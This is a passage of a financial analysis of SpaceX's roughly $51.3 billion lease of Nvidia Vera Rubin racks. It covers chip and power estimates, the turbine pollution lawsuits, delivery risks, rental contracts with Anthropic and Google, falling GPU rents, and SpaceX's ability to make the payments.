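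The second and third rows come from Nvidia's product page, and the last comes from a post on the company's blog, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026). Nvidia chose workloads that suit the new rack, such as AI agents that reread long documents at every step, and "up to" means the best result it found. A customer running short, simple chats would probably gain much less.

Analysts at the research firm Bernstein estimate that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin equipment does about 2.1 times as many calculations as a gigawatt of Blackwell, and that each dollar buys about 1.8 times as many, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. These ratios are much smaller than 3.5 because the new rack uses more power and costs more. They are still large enough to worry noteholders, because Nvidia's next generation could improve as much again before SpaceX has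 finished paying for this one.

Each rack has a rated power of 220 kilowatts, about the average consumption of 180 American homes. In June, Bernstein estimated the price of a rack at about $9.1 million, including $3.96 million for the GPUs, at roughly $55,000 each, and another $3.2 million for memory and storage. Bernstein believes an earlier press figure of $8 million was based on out-of-date memory prices. It expects the fast memory attached to the GPUs to rise from $16.60 a gigabyte to about $53 in 2027. That increase alone would add about $750,000 to the cost of a rack, which holds 20.7 terabytes of this memory.

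### How much equipment $51.3 billion buys

At $9.1 million per rack, $51.3 billion would buy about 5,640 racks containing 406,000 GPUs. But some of the money will go on "related equipment", which could include cooling units, storage and the network between racks. The price per rack is also uncertain. SpaceX may get a discount for such a large order, or memory may cost even more than Bernstein expects. The table below allows for both.

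| | Fewer chips | Middle estimate | More chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per rack | $10 million | $9.1 million | $8 million |
| Share of the money spent on racks | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Racks | 4,100 | 5,070 | 6,410 |
| GPUs | 295,000 | 365,000 | 462,000 |
| Power of the racks | 0.9 GW | 1.1 GW | 1.4 GW |
| Power of the whole data centre | 1.2 GW | 1.4 GW | 1.8 GW |

The middle estimate is about 13 times the size of a 27,500-GPU system that Nvidia is helping to build in Japan, which it promotes as the world's first national AI infrastructure. The whole range depends on the lessor buying the full $51.3 billion of equipment, and on nearly all of it being NVL72 racks and related hardware.

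The last row is higher because a data centre also needs power for cooling and loses some in its wiring. Bernstein assumes that racks take about 78% of the total. Nvidia's planning figure is much more favorable, at 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts. At that rate, the entire site in the middle estimate would need only 0.9 GW, which is less than the combined rating of the racks. The figure is for sites that use Nvidia's MaxLPS software, which fits more computing into a fixed power budget, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026). That presumably works because racks rarely all run at full power at once. SpaceX is short of electricity, so it has good reason to try the software, though some racks may have to slow down at busy times.

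SpaceX had 1.7 GW of "nameplate compute" on 30 September 2026, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier. Cape Fear Advisors explains that SpaceX calculates this by multiplying the number of GPUs it has installed by their power draw, leaving out cooling and other losses. It should therefore be compared with the power of the leased racks alone, estimated at 0.9 to 1.4 GW. The lease would increase September's capacity by 53% to 83%, and the middle estimate matches the 1.1 GW that SpaceX added over the previous twelve months.

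The new chips would increase SpaceX's computing by a larger proportion than its power demand. If the older chips are about as efficient as Blackwell, 1.1 GW of Vera Rubin racks would do as much computing as 2.3 GW of the older chips, and SpaceX's total computing would more than double from September's level.

SpaceX's own spending figures lead to a different estimate. Cape Fear Advisors estimates a cost of $22.5 billion to $34.5 billion per gigawatt, so $51.3 billion would buy 1.5 to 2.3 GW. The lower cost comes from SpaceX's forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026, and the higher one from dividing its AI capital expenditure so far by its installed capacity. This range is almost certainly too high for this lease, because SpaceX has mostly been installing older, cheaper chips, and the lower cost leaves out equipment that it leases or hasn't yet paid for.

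Even 1.4 GW would be a small part of the capacity SpaceX says it will build. The company expected to end 2026 with 2.5 to 3 GW, and Musk said on the October earnings call that he would be surprised if it had less than 13 GW at the end of 2027. The lease would supply about a tenth of the 10 GW or more that SpaceX would have to add that year. Either SpaceX still has to find other funding for most of the chips it needs to reach 13 GW, or it will miss that target by a wide margin.

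### Memphis and Southaven

SpaceX can put the equipment in any data centre it chooses, but Colossus is the obvious candidate because it already has buildings, staff and paying customers. The complex was still growing in the autumn. On the October call, Johnsen said that new infrastructure was coming online in Memphis and in Southaven, just across the Mississippi border, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). SpaceX was also offering employees 20% extra pay for six-week assignments at the two sites, which suggests it was short of workers to finish the job.

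Much of the power comes from natural gas that SpaceX burns on site. Connecting a load this size to the grid can take years, while a company can truck in gas turbines and start them within months. In May, TechInsights (2026) estimated that SpaceX had one gigawatt of computing capacity "behind the meter", meaning that it doesn't depend on power from the grid. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that by September dozens of temporary turbines were supporting the expansion of Colossus, and people nearby were fighting the company over permits and pollution.

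The most serious challenge is a federal lawsuit by the NAACP, the civil rights organization, which accuses SpaceX of running turbines in Southaven illegally. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that the facility allegedly emits more than 5,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* reports that residents have also proposed a class action over noise from the power plant, which they say has lowered their home values.

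The judge refused SpaceX's request to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit and confirmed that the Clean Air Act allows the organization to sue, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*. In 2025, xAI responded to complaints about its Memphis turbines by saying that the temporary units complied with all applicable laws. The court hasn't yet decided whether the Southaven turbines comply.

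The US government backs SpaceX and told the court that the data centre was critical to military efforts. *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that in September the government asked to join the case, or to have it paused while the government appealed. The lawsuit has continued, and *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) quotes a statement that courts have "repeatedly rejected" attempts by xAI and the Justice Department.

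If the NAACP wins, the judge could impose fines, require pollution controls or order SpaceX to switch turbines off. A complete shutdown seems unlikely, since courts often give companies time to comply and the government would argue strongly against it. But a partial shutdown would be expensive. On Bernstein's assumptions, each 100 megawatts of lost power would idle about 360 Vera Rubin racks worth $3.2 billion, and SpaceX would owe around $200 million of rent on them in the first quarter.

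### A new site at Starbase

SpaceX is also planning a data centre at Starbase, the Texas company town around its launch site. The first phase would cost about $24 billion and pair the computers with a gas-fired power plant on about 444 acres, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Plans $24 Billion First Phase for Texas AI Power and Computing* (2026).

*SpaceX plans $24 billion data center* (Ardary, 2026) reports that the site was part of the neighbouring city of Brownsville until earlier in 2026, when the city gave up the land at SpaceX's request. The plan sidesteps a moratorium, according to *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase* (Garcia, 2026), and Starbase scheduled a public hearing on a possible tax break for it. SpaceX can expect a friendlier reception there than in Memphis or Southaven, but state politics may be less favourable. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build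 a s $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* describes a 10 GW site due for approval in December and warns that a new governor might oppose it.

SpaceX has asked Texas regulators to approve 35 gas turbines near the Port of Brownsville, totalling about 748 megawatts, according to The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026). The application lists an industry code for data processing, so the turbines are presumably for the data centre. They could power about 2,700 Vera Rubin racks, or roughly half the middle estimate.

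In the same application, SpaceX agrees to keep nitrogen oxide emissions 1.14 tons below the level that would require a federal permit. Companies often legally avoid a slower review by accepting such a limit, but this one leaves almost no margin. SpaceX might have to run the turbines less than it wants, and opponents could check its emissions against a precise number.

A separate permit document covers a much larger supply, about 4.3 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation in Texas* (2026). The 4.3 GW would be about three times what all the leased equipment needs, even on Bernstein's less favorable assumptions. Bloom's fuel cells make electricity from natural gas without burning it, so they emit much less nitrogen oxide than turbines.

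It isn't clear whether the $24 billion includes chips. Bernstein estimates that a complete data centre costs about $47 billion per gigawatt, of which about $15 billion is for land, buildings and power equipment. So $24 billion would pay for about half a gigawatt with chips, or 1.6 gigawatts without them. If the figure excludes chips, the leased racks could help fill Starbase, and the $24 billion would be in addition to the $51.3 billion.

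Starbase probably won't be ready for the first deliveries. xAI got its first Memphis cluster running in 122 days, but it started with an existing factory. At Starbase, SpaceX was still seeking permits and tax relief in November. Work at a similar pace from January could, at best, have some racks running by May. Equipment that arrives near the end of June has a better chance of going to Starbase.

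### What could delay the chips

SpaceX expects the equipment to arrive in the first half of 2027. Musk announced the financing in an October post replying to the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who had warned that tighter financing and late construction could leave AI computing capacity idle in 2027. Musk agreed with the warning, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*.

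To receive 5,070 racks in six months, SpaceX would have to take in about 28 a day. ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), which describes a rack arriving at Microsoft in August, reports that each one weighs about 1.8 tonnes, is fragile and can go only into a data centre prepared for the load. If the floor, liquid cooling or power isn't ready, SpaceX will have to store the racks while paying rent.

SpaceX added only 0.3 GW of capacity in the quarter to September. Installing the leased racks over two quarters would require almost twice that pace, even if SpaceX installed nothing else. The company says it has already sped up, and on the October call it spoke of bringing about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips online each month, which Cape Fear Advisors estimates at 0.28 GW or more. If SpaceX does end 2026 with 2.5 to 3 GW, the lease's schedule will look manageable, but with 2 GW, much of the new equipment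 will probably sit idle until there is power for it.

SpaceX could also make room by removing older chips. Bernstein notes that operators who can't get more power may have to do this. A gigawatt would then produce about twice as much computing, but SpaceX would have to switch off chips that customers may be using and that it may still be paying for. Removing the oldest chips in Memphis makes more sense than removing those it installed in 2026.

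Nvidia's production seems less likely to cause a long delay. The company says the rack is in "full production", and Supermicro's shipments and Microsoft's delivery show that customers are receiving it. But Nvidia also says it is still "ramping" up, so early supply may be tight, and SpaceX has to compete for it with much larger cloud companies. Memory could also limit supply. Bernstein warns of a shortage of the type that the Vera CPUs use, and suggests that Nvidia might ship racks with less of it and let customers add more later. SpaceX would then get its racks on time but might be unable to use them fully for some jobs.

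The newest risk comes from Taiwan, where manufacturers make Nvidia's advanced chips and assemble them into servers. On 4 December, the day SpaceX filed its lease terms, Nvidia said it was "re-evaluating certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" to see whether they complied with US rules. It also said weaknesses in its internal financial controls had delayed its quarterly report. Taiwan's main share index fell as much as 5% the following Monday, according to Morningstar's *Taiwan Stocks Fall After Nvidia Says Re-Evaluating Shipments* (2026), a Dow Jones story. Charu Chanana, a strategist at the broker Saxo Markets, saw a risk of stricter export limits and late deliveries.

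Taiwan's government is considering wider export controls on advanced chips while it works with the United States to investigate possible illegal transshipment, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*. The concern is that someone is sending chips through other places to China, where Washington bans the sale of Nvidia's best products. Racks going to a US company's data centre in Tennessee are an unlikely target, but extra checks on everything leaving Taiwan could delay them. A server maker under investigation might also have to stop shipping.

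Two Taiwanese server makers, Asus and Compal, said their operations were continuing, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations* (2026). Neither SpaceX nor Apollo has disclosed who is building SpaceX's racks, so those racks may come from other makers. For now, a delay of weeks to some batches seems more plausible than a loss of supply. SpaceX could benefit from a short delay if its buildings were running late, because rent on a batch doesn't start until delivery.

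### The plan for data centres in orbit

SpaceX plans to use the leased chips on the ground, as the lenders wanted, but it also wants to put data centres in space. In its *S-1* (2026), an early version of its prospectus, the company argues that reusable rockets and its experience of mass-producing satellites would let it deploy AI computing in orbit quickly and cheaply. It has filed plans for as many as a million satellites to do so. Data centres in orbit could draw power from constant sunlight, without turbines that neighbours might object to.

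A satellite has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so it has to radiate the heat from large panels. TechInsights is therefore too generous in describing cooling in orbit as free. Coolant can enter a Vera Rubin rack at 45°C, and at that temperature a flat panel facing empty space on both sides sheds about a kilowatt per square metre. One rack would need around 200 square metres of radiator. It would also need over 500 square metres of solar panels for power. All the leased racks together would need about a square kilometre of radiators.

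SpaceX may eventually use its own chips in orbit instead. It is planning a chip factory called Terafab, which it expects to reach volume production in 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

SpaceX could use some of the leased chips in Texas to support its orbital plan. According to EconoTimes' account of the fuel-cell permit, the company intends to use computers at Starbase to train an AI model for Starmind, its planned network of data-centre satellites. If some of the leased racks go there, SpaceX will be paying rent on them partly to prepare for a business that doesn't yet exist, and that work will earn nothing from customers in the meantime.

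## Who will use the computing capacity

SpaceX has not said how it will divide the leased chips between its own AI work and the companies that rent computing from it. No customer has publicly signed up for them. SpaceX's known contracts to rent out computing were all due to reach full size by December 2026, before the leased chips arrive, so those contracts cover other equipment. Anthropic and Google can leave their contracts by the spring of 2027, while SpaceX will owe rent on the new chips for about five years.

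### Grok, Cursor and the tenants

SpaceX needs computing capacity to train new versions of Grok and to run the versions people already use (inference). It also needs capacity for Cursor, the coding tool it agreed to buy for $60 billion (SpaceX, 2026). Training needs large, tightly connected clusters, but a company can spread inference over smaller ones because it consists of many separate requests.

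SpaceX began renting out chips because it had spare ones. It moved its own training to Colossus II and let Anthropic take over the original Colossus, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX told investors that the arrangement would "monetize unused compute capacity" and that it expected to sign similar contracts.

In the third quarter, one rental customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion, which was roughly two-thirds of the AI business's revenue. SpaceX's report calls it "Customer B", and Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts rental at more than half of SpaceX's revenue, which is probably too high. The AI business had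 about $1 billion in non-rental revenue in the second quarter, based on figures from SiliconANGLE (2026). If it had at least that much again in the third, rental brought in no more than about 45% of SpaceX's revenue.

At the rate Google pays, SpaceX loses about $84 million in rent when an internal team uses 10,000 chips for a month. Udinmwen reports that Musk warned engineers they could lose their jobs for "wasting GPUs" and that he has sidelined projects such as Grok Imagine, which makes pictures and video.

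In early December, Musk said SpaceX wanted to rent chips from other companies to run Grok, so that all the capacity it hadn't rented out at Colossus II could go to training. He would consider only Nvidia GB300 chips that were already switched on, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Renting out chips while looking for others to rent can make sense because small clusters are good enough for inference, and SpaceX's large connected ones are worth more for training or to a customer like Anthropic.

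By a rough estimate, SpaceX still keeps more than half its capacity for itself. The Anthropic and Google contracts originally covered about 435,000 chips. If SpaceX sells its newer capacity at $10 to $12 per chip per hour, Anthropic's later expansion and a third, unnamed contract would cover another 340,000 to 405,000. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, these chips would draw about 1.1 gigawatts in total, compared with the 2.5 to 3 gigawatts SpaceX expected to have by the end of 2026. The rented share would be higher if SpaceX missed that target or has other large customers.

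It is unclear how the leased chips will be used. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to build a 3-gigawatt expansion before finding customers, then offer much of it for short-term rental. Musk's December posts suggest that unrented chips would be used to train Grok. SpaceX could do both, and it has good reason to delay the decision until it sees what customers will pay in 2027.

### The known contracts

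| Customer | Monthly fee | Chips covered | Start | Planned end | Right to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, original terms | $1.25 billion | About 325,000 | May 2026, at a reduced fee for two months | May 2029 | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| Anthropic, amended terms | About $3.1 billion | Not disclosed | Full rate expected from December 2026 | During 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
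| Google | $920 million | About 110,000 | October 2026 | June 2029 | 90 days' notice from January 2027 |
| Unnamed | About $1.11 billion | Not disclosed | 1 December 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The amended Anthropic fee replaces the original one rather than adding to it. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes the new terms from Anthropic's October share-sale filing, which puts the total at up to $120.5 billion. A month earlier, the total was up to $84.5 billion, according to *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (凤凰网, 2026).

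Johnsen announced the unnamed customer's contract at a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September. The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) treats the customer as new, but it could be Anthropic again. Anthropic signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October, and its higher fee starts in the same month as the unnamed customer's contract. The $36 billion increase in Anthropic's total also equals about 32 months at $1.11 billion a month, which would run from December 2026 to the summer of 2029, though this may be a coincidence. Adding the $1.11 billion to Anthropic's $3.1 billion could therefore count the same money twice. SpaceX's known contracts bring in $5.1 billion a month from December if the customer is new and about $4 billion if it is Anthropic.

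SpaceX may also have smaller customers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that SpaceX had signed $6.7 billion of cloud deals for the second half of the year, although some of that could be the Anthropic and Google contracts. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that SpaceX was also discussing a contract with the Pentagon in July. Musk has said that SpaceX's forecasts assume no sales to OpenAI, one of the few companies big enough to rent hundreds of thousands of chips.

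Google could end its contract if SpaceX failed to provide the chips by 30 September, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). After a one-month grace period, Google could either leave at once or keep the chips that had arrived and pay less. SpaceX probably delivered the chips in time. Press reports from late October and late November describe Google as paying the full $920 million a month, and Musk says Google wants more capacity. But the reports may only be repeating the contract price, and neither company has confirmed the delivery.

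### What a chip earns

Google pays about $8,400 per chip per month, or $920 million divided by 110,000. Over a month of 730 hours, that is $11.46 an hour. Anthropic's original contract works out at less than half as much:

| | Per chip per month | Per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $8,400 | $11.46 |
| Anthropic, original terms | $3,850 | $5.27 |
| SpaceX's November price for small clusters of Blackwell chips | $7,300 to $8,800 | $10 to $12 |
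| SpaceX's offer of H200 chips for early 2027 | $3,650 | About $5 |
| Lease rent SpaceX will owe on a Vera Rubin chip, first year | $2,850 | $3.90 |

Anthropic probably paid less because it was renting older chips. The original Colossus contains H100s and H200s, which predate Blackwell, and some newer GB200s. Google's rate is close to SpaceX's current price for Blackwell, so Google probably has mostly newer chips. Google's fee also covers memory and general-purpose processors.

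The last row assumes the lease pays for 365,000 chips, the middle estimate. With more or fewer chips, the hourly rent would be between $3.10 and $4.80. SpaceX would therefore cover its lease payments if it rented out the new chips all the time at about a third of Google's price, though it would also have to pay for power, buildings and staff. A Vera Rubin chip should at first earn more than a Blackwell chip because it does much more work.

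SpaceX has forecast $300 billion to $500 billion of revenue from its AI computing business once it has 10 gigawatts running. At that rate, the 1.1 gigawatts of leased racks would earn $33 billion to $55 billion a year. Renting them all out at Google's price per chip would bring in about $37 billion, so the forecast isn't absurd at 2026 prices. But those prices may not hold if SpaceX alone adds 10 gigawatts of capacity.

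### Ninety days against five years

SpaceX's rental contracts are planned to last about three years, but the customers can leave on 90 days' notice. Google could give notice at the start of January 2027 and leave by early April. Anthropic could leave one agreement in early April and the other at the end of May. If both left at the first opportunity, they would pay SpaceX between $16 billion and $22 billion from December onwards, depending on how Anthropic's fee splits between its agreements. SpaceX will pay about $60 billion under its chip lease, which it can't end by giving notice. The customers could make their last payments before the last of the leased chips arrive.

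SpaceX valued the contracts it signed in the second quarter at $14.1 billion, although the Anthropic and Google deals were nominally worth about $75 billion. It was probably counting only what the two customers would have paid if they had left as soon as the terms at the time allowed, which was roughly $12 billion to $15 billion.

Musk presented the short notice period as an advantage. Cape Fear Advisors reports that he wrote on X in May, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX can take the chips back if it needs them for Grok or if another customer offers more. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that customers can use the same clause to leave when cheaper computing becomes available.

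The clause applies equally to both sides. SpaceX can threaten to leave and ask for more if rental prices rise, and the customer can threaten to leave and ask for a lower price if they fall. If the market price of the chips Google rents dropped from $11.46 an hour to $8, Google could save about $280 million a month by moving or by persuading SpaceX to match the lower price. SpaceX would lose that income while its new chips were also earning less than planned, and its lease payments would stay the same.

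In May, the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered publishing its Anthropic agreements. A company generally has to file a contract on which its business is "substantially dependent". SpaceX replied that it wasn't dependent on them, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and SpaceX could easily rent the chips to someone else or use them itself. The argument about notice is weaker now that Anthropic supplies a third of SpaceX's revenue and neither company can give notice before January.

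SpaceX's claim that it could easily find another tenant will soon be tested on a small scale. SemiAnalysis reported in November that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX began offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23% below the market price of $6.53, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. At that price, the chips would bring in about $180 million a month, close to what the same number earned at Anthropic's original average rate. Finding a tenant for all of Anthropic's chips at once would be much harder, especially with another 365,000 chips on the way.

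### Will Anthropic and Google stay?

Anthropic's executives told stock analysts in early November that the SpaceX contract would not continue past mid-2027, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久* (2026). Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take all the capacity back, but he expected the opposite. IT之家 reports that a few days later, he said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more capacity.

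Both sides had a financial interest in their accounts. Anthropic was talking to analysts whose opinions could affect its share price, and it had reason to present an expensive contract as temporary. Musk made his claims in the same month that Apollo and Goldman Sachs were selling notes that depend on SpaceX's ability to pay. Both accounts could be partly right, since Anthropic could give up old H200s and rent newer chips.

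Anthropic's other computing contracts make a complete exit from the SpaceX contract by mid-2027 look difficult. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that Anthropic expects to spend about $46 billion on longer-term computing from other suppliers in the year to September 2027. The SpaceX contract would cost $37 billion a year at the full rate. Anthropic has also arranged $214 billion of capacity that can be cancelled or that depends on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals, but it expects only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027. Long-term capacity is cheaper, so if Anthropic switched, its bill would fall by more than its computing capacity. But it would still need a great deal of replacement capacity within a few months.

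Anthropic seems more likely to use its right to leave as leverage for a lower price or newer chips, and to reduce its use of SpaceX's capacity gradually as other capacity arrives. It has alternatives to SpaceX. In July, it was reportedly discussing a two-year contract with Meta worth up to $10 billion.

Google has less at stake with SpaceX and makes its own AI chips, so it could probably leave more easily. Musk says Google has expressed interest in renting more capacity, but Google also has the right to leave in 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Expressing interest doesn't commit Google to anything, so it is much weaker evidence than a contract with a longer minimum term would be.

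### The fall in rental prices

Customers' right to leave became more important in November, when rental prices started to fall. Contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips dropped 10% that month, the first monthly fall for most contracts in SemiAnalysis's records. SpaceX cut its own price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, which was about what its large customers were paying.

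The data company Ornn's index of actual rentals shows a similar fall. By late November, the B300 was 24% below its October peak, at $10.87 an hour, and the B200 was 8.8% below its peak, at $9.07, according to SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. But prices had risen very quickly before the fall, and Parekh reports that the B200 still cost 48% more than in late August.

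Musk answered that rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for large, tightly connected clusters, and that SpaceX's average rent per chip was going up, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). This is plausible, because few companies can offer tens of thousands of connected chips. But the average could also rise because SpaceX was adding newer, more expensive chips, even if the rent on each type was flat or falling. SpaceX hasn't published prices that would show which is happening.

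SemiAnalysis attributes the November fall to new supply rather than weaker demand. For most of 2026, buyers with easy access to finance reserved nearly all new chips for up to five years, leaving few for anyone who wanted a shorter contract. More capacity is now on offer for 2027, including SpaceX's own expansion and about 300 megawatts that lost its foreign customers because of new US export rules. Renters can already book up to 20,000 GB300s from February.

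SpaceX expects the shortage to last. On its August earnings call, it said demand for AI computing was growing by 200% a year and supply by only 20%, according to a Chinese-language summary in StatementDog's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The supply figure looks far too low. JPMorgan estimated in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. A lack of electricity could leave some chips idle, but supply would probably still grow by much more than 20%.

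### If many neoclouds fail

In October, Musk predicted that most neoclouds would fail or merge, but he named no companies and set no date, so the prediction is hard to test. Some failures seem likely, because many neoclouds have borrowed heavily and have no other business to support them. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two of the largest, fell 11% in one day in late November. But smaller companies can still get help from Nvidia, which has a programme with Firmus, SharonAI and others to bring more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years.

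Some neoclouds may also have steadier rental income than SpaceX. A company that rents its chips to a financially strong customer on a five-year contract that the customer can't cancel can survive falling rental prices as long as the customer pays. SpaceX's protection comes from Starlink and its launch business, not from its computing contracts. The neoclouds most at risk have large debts and short contracts, or haven't finished building.

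The failure of a neocloud wouldn't immediately reduce the supply of chips. Suppose a neocloud needs $6 per chip per hour, with $1 going to power and staff and the rest to its debts. If the market price falls to $4, it can't repay its lenders. But whoever takes over the chips will keep renting them out, because $4 is still well above the $1 it takes to run them. A new owner that bought the chips cheaply could charge even less than the old one. If many neoclouds failed, rents could therefore fall at first, particularly for the small clusters whose prices are already falling.

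Over a longer period, the effect would probably reverse. Companies that can't borrow don't order more chips, so the supply of computing capacity would grow more slowly, and the surviving suppliers would have fewer competitors. Renters who had lost service when a supplier failed might pay more for a supplier they expected to last. Nvidia could weaken this effect by selling the chips from cancelled orders to other buyers, perhaps including SpaceX.

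If a shakeout began in early 2027, SpaceX would be looking for tenants for the leased chips, and perhaps for those that Anthropic gave back, while competing with lenders renting out failed companies' equipment at low prices. Low prices could also help SpaceX as a customer, since it wants to rent GB300s to run Grok and neoclouds are among the obvious suppliers. Rents might rise afterward, but that would help SpaceX only if it could keep paying for the chips until then.

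## Whether SpaceX can carry the payments

SpaceX earned enough in the September 2026 quarter to cover the lease's early rent of about $3.2 billion a quarter, and it held nearly $90 billion in cash and securities. Even if it lost its largest computing customer, it could probably keep paying the rent for years, provided it stopped building data centres. However, it might already have spent the cash before losing that customer. At the rate SpaceX plans to spend in late 2026, its money would run out at about the time the last leased chips arrive.

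### The September quarter

According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026), revenue rose 161% from a year earlier to $14.58 billion, and SpaceX made a net profit of $4.4 billion, compared with a loss of $1.1 billion in the same quarter of 2025. The table below combines figures from SpaceX's second-quarter results letter with third-quarter figures from Second Order by TKN. The third-quarter figure for Connectivity and Space is total revenue minus AI revenue.

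| Revenue in 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity and Space | $3.88 billion | $5.25 billion | $7.02 billion |
| AI (now Super Intelligence) | $0.82 billion | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| Total | $4.69 billion | $7.81 billion | $14.58 billion |

SpaceX's AI revenue was no higher in early 2026 than in summer 2025. It then rose ninefold in six months, mostly because SpaceX began renting out computing capacity. SpaceX has had only one quarter of AI revenue at this level, and the lease commits it to nineteen quarters of rent.

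The early rent would take about 22% of the September quarter's revenue, or 42% of its AI revenue. The $4.4 billion profit would cover it, and the cash available was probably higher, because depreciation, the yearly loss in value of equipment SpaceX has already bought, lowers profit without using cash. SatNews' *SpaceX Returns to Profitability With $4.4 Billion Third Quarter* (2026) attributes the profit to growth in Starlink and computing, which suggests it wasn't mainly a one-off gain. Some of it was probably interest on SpaceX's cash, though. At 4% a year, $90 billion earns about $900 million a quarter, and that income will shrink as SpaceX spends the money.

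SpaceX's capital spending in the third quarter was $19.6 billion, about $5 billion more than its revenue. It expects to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter. On 30 September it had $51.3 billion in cash, according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), which happens to match the maximum price of the leased equipment. It also had $38.6 billion in securities it could sell quickly and an unused $5 billion credit line, against debt of $38 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026).

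SpaceX told investors that it expected to have enough money for at least the next twelve months, a period that includes the first rent payments. The company was counting on "other financing activities" as well as the cash it already had, so its forecast depends partly on lenders continuing to lend.

### The debts SpaceX is already paying

SpaceX will be paying two groups of creditors before the first rent on the new chips is due. One is the investors who bought the $25 billion of bonds in June, whom it owes nearly $1.5 billion of interest a year but no principal until 2031. The other is Valor, which leases older AI chips to SpaceX and whose founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director.

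SpaceX owed about $12.9 billion on three Valor leases at the end of September, slightly less than in June. Of that, $2.2 billion is due within a year. Reuters' *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* gives $20 billion for AI lease obligations. The higher figure probably includes future interest and equipment that hadn't arrived, neither of which counts as debt yet.

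The Valor leases are expensive. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that they cost at least 9.81% a year, by multiplying the second quarter's interest of $327 million by four and dividing by the $13.3 billion owed at the end of that quarter. The rate is higher if the debt grew during the quarter, because the average balance was then smaller. The debt probably did grow, since Treasury & Risk (2026) puts SpaceX's long-term debt at about $29 billion at the end of March, including the $20 billion bridge loan, which leaves about $9 billion at most for the Valor leases. On an average balance of about $11 billion, the rate would be nearly 12%.

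SpaceX's June bonds cost it 6.03% a year including fees, but Valor's higher rate doesn't by itself show that the director's firm got a generous deal. xAI arranged the first lease as a separate company with junk debt, and investors who take first losses expect high returns. If Apollo wanted 8% on its 65% share of the February lease and the other investors wanted 13%, the blended cost would be about 9.75%. However, outside lenders have now priced a much larger chip lease at 8.28%, and SpaceX would pay about $1.7 billion more interest over the life of that lease at Valor's minimum rate.

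Together, the bonds and the Valor leases will cost SpaceX about $4.9 billion over the next year, or $1.2 billion a quarter. Once the new lease is fully running, SpaceX's debt payments will total about $4.4 billion a quarter. None of these creditors has a general right to be paid before the others. Valor has a claim on the older chips and Apollo's vehicle has one on the new chips, while the bondholders depend on everything else SpaceX owns.

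### If AI revenue falls or the power is late

Anthropic apparently supplied about $5 billion of the September quarter's revenue, and it will be able to leave on 90 days' notice. If it left and SpaceX found no replacement, AI revenue would fall to about $2.5 billion, almost the same as in the second quarter, so that quarter's results give some idea of how SpaceX would cope.

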